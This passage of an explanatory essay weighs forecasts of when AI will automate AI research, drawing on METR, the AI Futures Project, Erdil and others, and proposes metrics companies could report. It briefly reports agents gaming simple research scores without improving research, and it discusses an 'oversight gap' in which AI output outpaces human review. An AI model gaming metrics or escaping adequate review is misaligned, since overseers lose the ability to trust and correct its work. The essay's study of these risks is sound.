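The last method is less reliable than it looks. If a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance, keeping only the runs that match it means relying on a few unusual combinations of assumptions. The team did not choose those combinations with this outcome in mind. The dates moved later when the researchers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, and they have not worked out why their model was so wrong.

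A result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3, which would be far less unusual in the old model. The best answer to this doubt is the first row of the table, which assumes no further speed-up from automation and still reaches 2027, because recent progress has been fast whatever caused it. But the five methods are not independent, since most rely on data from Anthropic and several on reports by its staff.

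Those reports do not clearly support the fourth method, which assumes that each index point now brings more help than the last. Staff reported a fourfold gain in April and a roughly 12-fold gain recently. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen about 17 points in between, so the reported gain grew by ln 3 ÷ 17, or about 6–7%, per point. That is no higher than the earlier 9%. The comparison is crude because the reports are informal and the company's index may not match Epoch's point for point.

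The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measured trends had advanced about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, made only a slight change. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the individual dates for AI that beats top human experts now range from September 2027 to September 2028.

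Small changes to a forecasting model can affect its forecast as much as new evidence. METR's *Notes* include a simpler version of the AI Futures model, with eight parameters, that Thomas Kwa published in February. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa made that forecast before METR's work at Anthropic, so it may also be out of date.

### Whether AI research is as easy to check as mathematics

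Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was AI's progress in mathematics, where models went from failing at high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

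Patel accepts that AI has been much better at solving mathematical problems than at asking new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the main goal is understanding. AI companies mainly want models that work better, which they can measure. Patel therefore argues that a huge number of small, well-defined discoveries would be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics, and that persistence and knowledge of many fields are enough to find them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Researchers had already identified attention as useful, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have assembled the transformer two years earlier.

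Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody first has to define the metric. In Wu's view, most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can improve without gaming it. Patel replied that good metrics already exist. For pretraining, one can measure prediction error on unseen text, and for more general ability, how quickly a model masters a new video game. Real advances also tend to show up on many measures. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also worked for text and images in general.

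This answers part of the objection. Prediction error is hard to fake, and ASI-ARCH's designs did lower it. But it does not measure a design's speed, and a model with low prediction error can still be poor at retrieving information from long texts. Someone had to notice that speed and retrieval matter. A large set of metrics is less likely to miss such qualities, although agents in the speedruns and InnovationEval found ways to raise even fairly simple scores without doing better research.

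*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further and questions whether the loop is coherent. Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that getting better at those tasks does not show that a model is better at everything else it would need to improve itself. Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model to converge on the same ideas, much as sound turns into noise when a microphone picks up its own speaker. The system needs another source of variety, and someone or something has to change the signal it is optimising, so it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

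Experiments on architecture search give some support to the worry about convergence. The LLM in LLMasTool kept making similar choices, and a search for linear attention stalled when its agents no longer had different backgrounds. But adding random draws or giving the agents different profiles helped in those cases, so the lack of variety looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental limit.

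Companies also do not run the closed loop that Salvaggio describes. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) describes a roughly $10 billion industry in which human experts design tasks for training AI, and argues that agents are now speeding up that work. The experts' tasks bring in new information from outside the loop. The need for experts also supports part of Salvaggio's point, because as long as they are necessary, their time is part of the 1 − f that limits the speed-up.

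### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says the main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity". This would require AI to keep making research more efficient, over many orders of magnitude, with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because the evidence for such a strong feedback loop is too weak to justify more.

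Erdil expects AI to keep improving, and predicts that in 2027 it will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores at about human speed. Erdil's timeline is longer because Erdil doubts that λ/β and σ are high enough to sustain an acceleration without more chips and data. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes one way the returns could fall. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the low apples quickly but cannot reach the high ones, so more robots would add very little.

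Kokotajlo answers that automated researchers could overcome the shortage of data and similar limits. Humans learn from far less data than today's models, so a better learning algorithm must be possible. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and that a large acceleration would probably follow. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI can find such an algorithm with the compute available, which is close to the question in dispute.

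Recent forecasting records count somewhat against long timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, were among those who most underestimated AI progress, and AI experts also expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. However, a good forecast of the next 18 months does not require a view on λ/β. Someone could predict next year's models correctly by extending a trend and still be wrong about what happens once AI does all the research.

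The experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop also disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off as AI did more of the research. CSET warns that new data may not settle the question, because each side has different assumptions about how AI research works and can fit the same data to its own view. An extreme acceleration could therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

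The events of November 2026 provide some evidence for and against this. The AI Futures Project changed its dates by a lot because of METR's report, so data can change people's minds. But the team already had a model in which automation leads to rapid acceleration, and it used METR's estimate to judge how far along Anthropic was. Erdil doubts that automation leads to rapid acceleration, and an estimate of one company's current pace provides little information about whether it does.

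### Measurements that would narrow the gap

The most useful data would be direct measurements of *f*, σ and *u*, and companies could collect most of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Cunningham and colleagues have their own list of requests, and several items on the two lists correspond to terms in the models.

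| Unknown quantity | What a company could report |
|---|---|
| *f*, the share of work that AI speeds up | How researchers divide their time between tasks |
| *s*, how much faster AI makes that work | Randomised trials comparing people with and without AI |
| Growth in research effort | Spending on staff, experiments and AI agents |
| σ, how well labour replaces compute | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both |
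| λ/β, the returns to research | Training compute of new models, to show how fast algorithms improve |

Asking managers is a cheaper substitute for an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more labour and others more compute. If managers thought that doubling the number of researchers would add almost nothing without more chips, that would suggest compute is a tight limit, although their answers would still be opinions.

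Chan and colleagues also want companies to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving them more time and better tools to review it. No single metric would show which is happening, but Chan and colleagues would see a serious warning if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. They also suggest surveying safety and capabilities research separately, since AI might speed up one much more than the other.

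CSET notes that the public depends on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Because much of the missing information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's sensitive information, but they could hide the fact that one company's research had begun to accelerate much faster than the rest.
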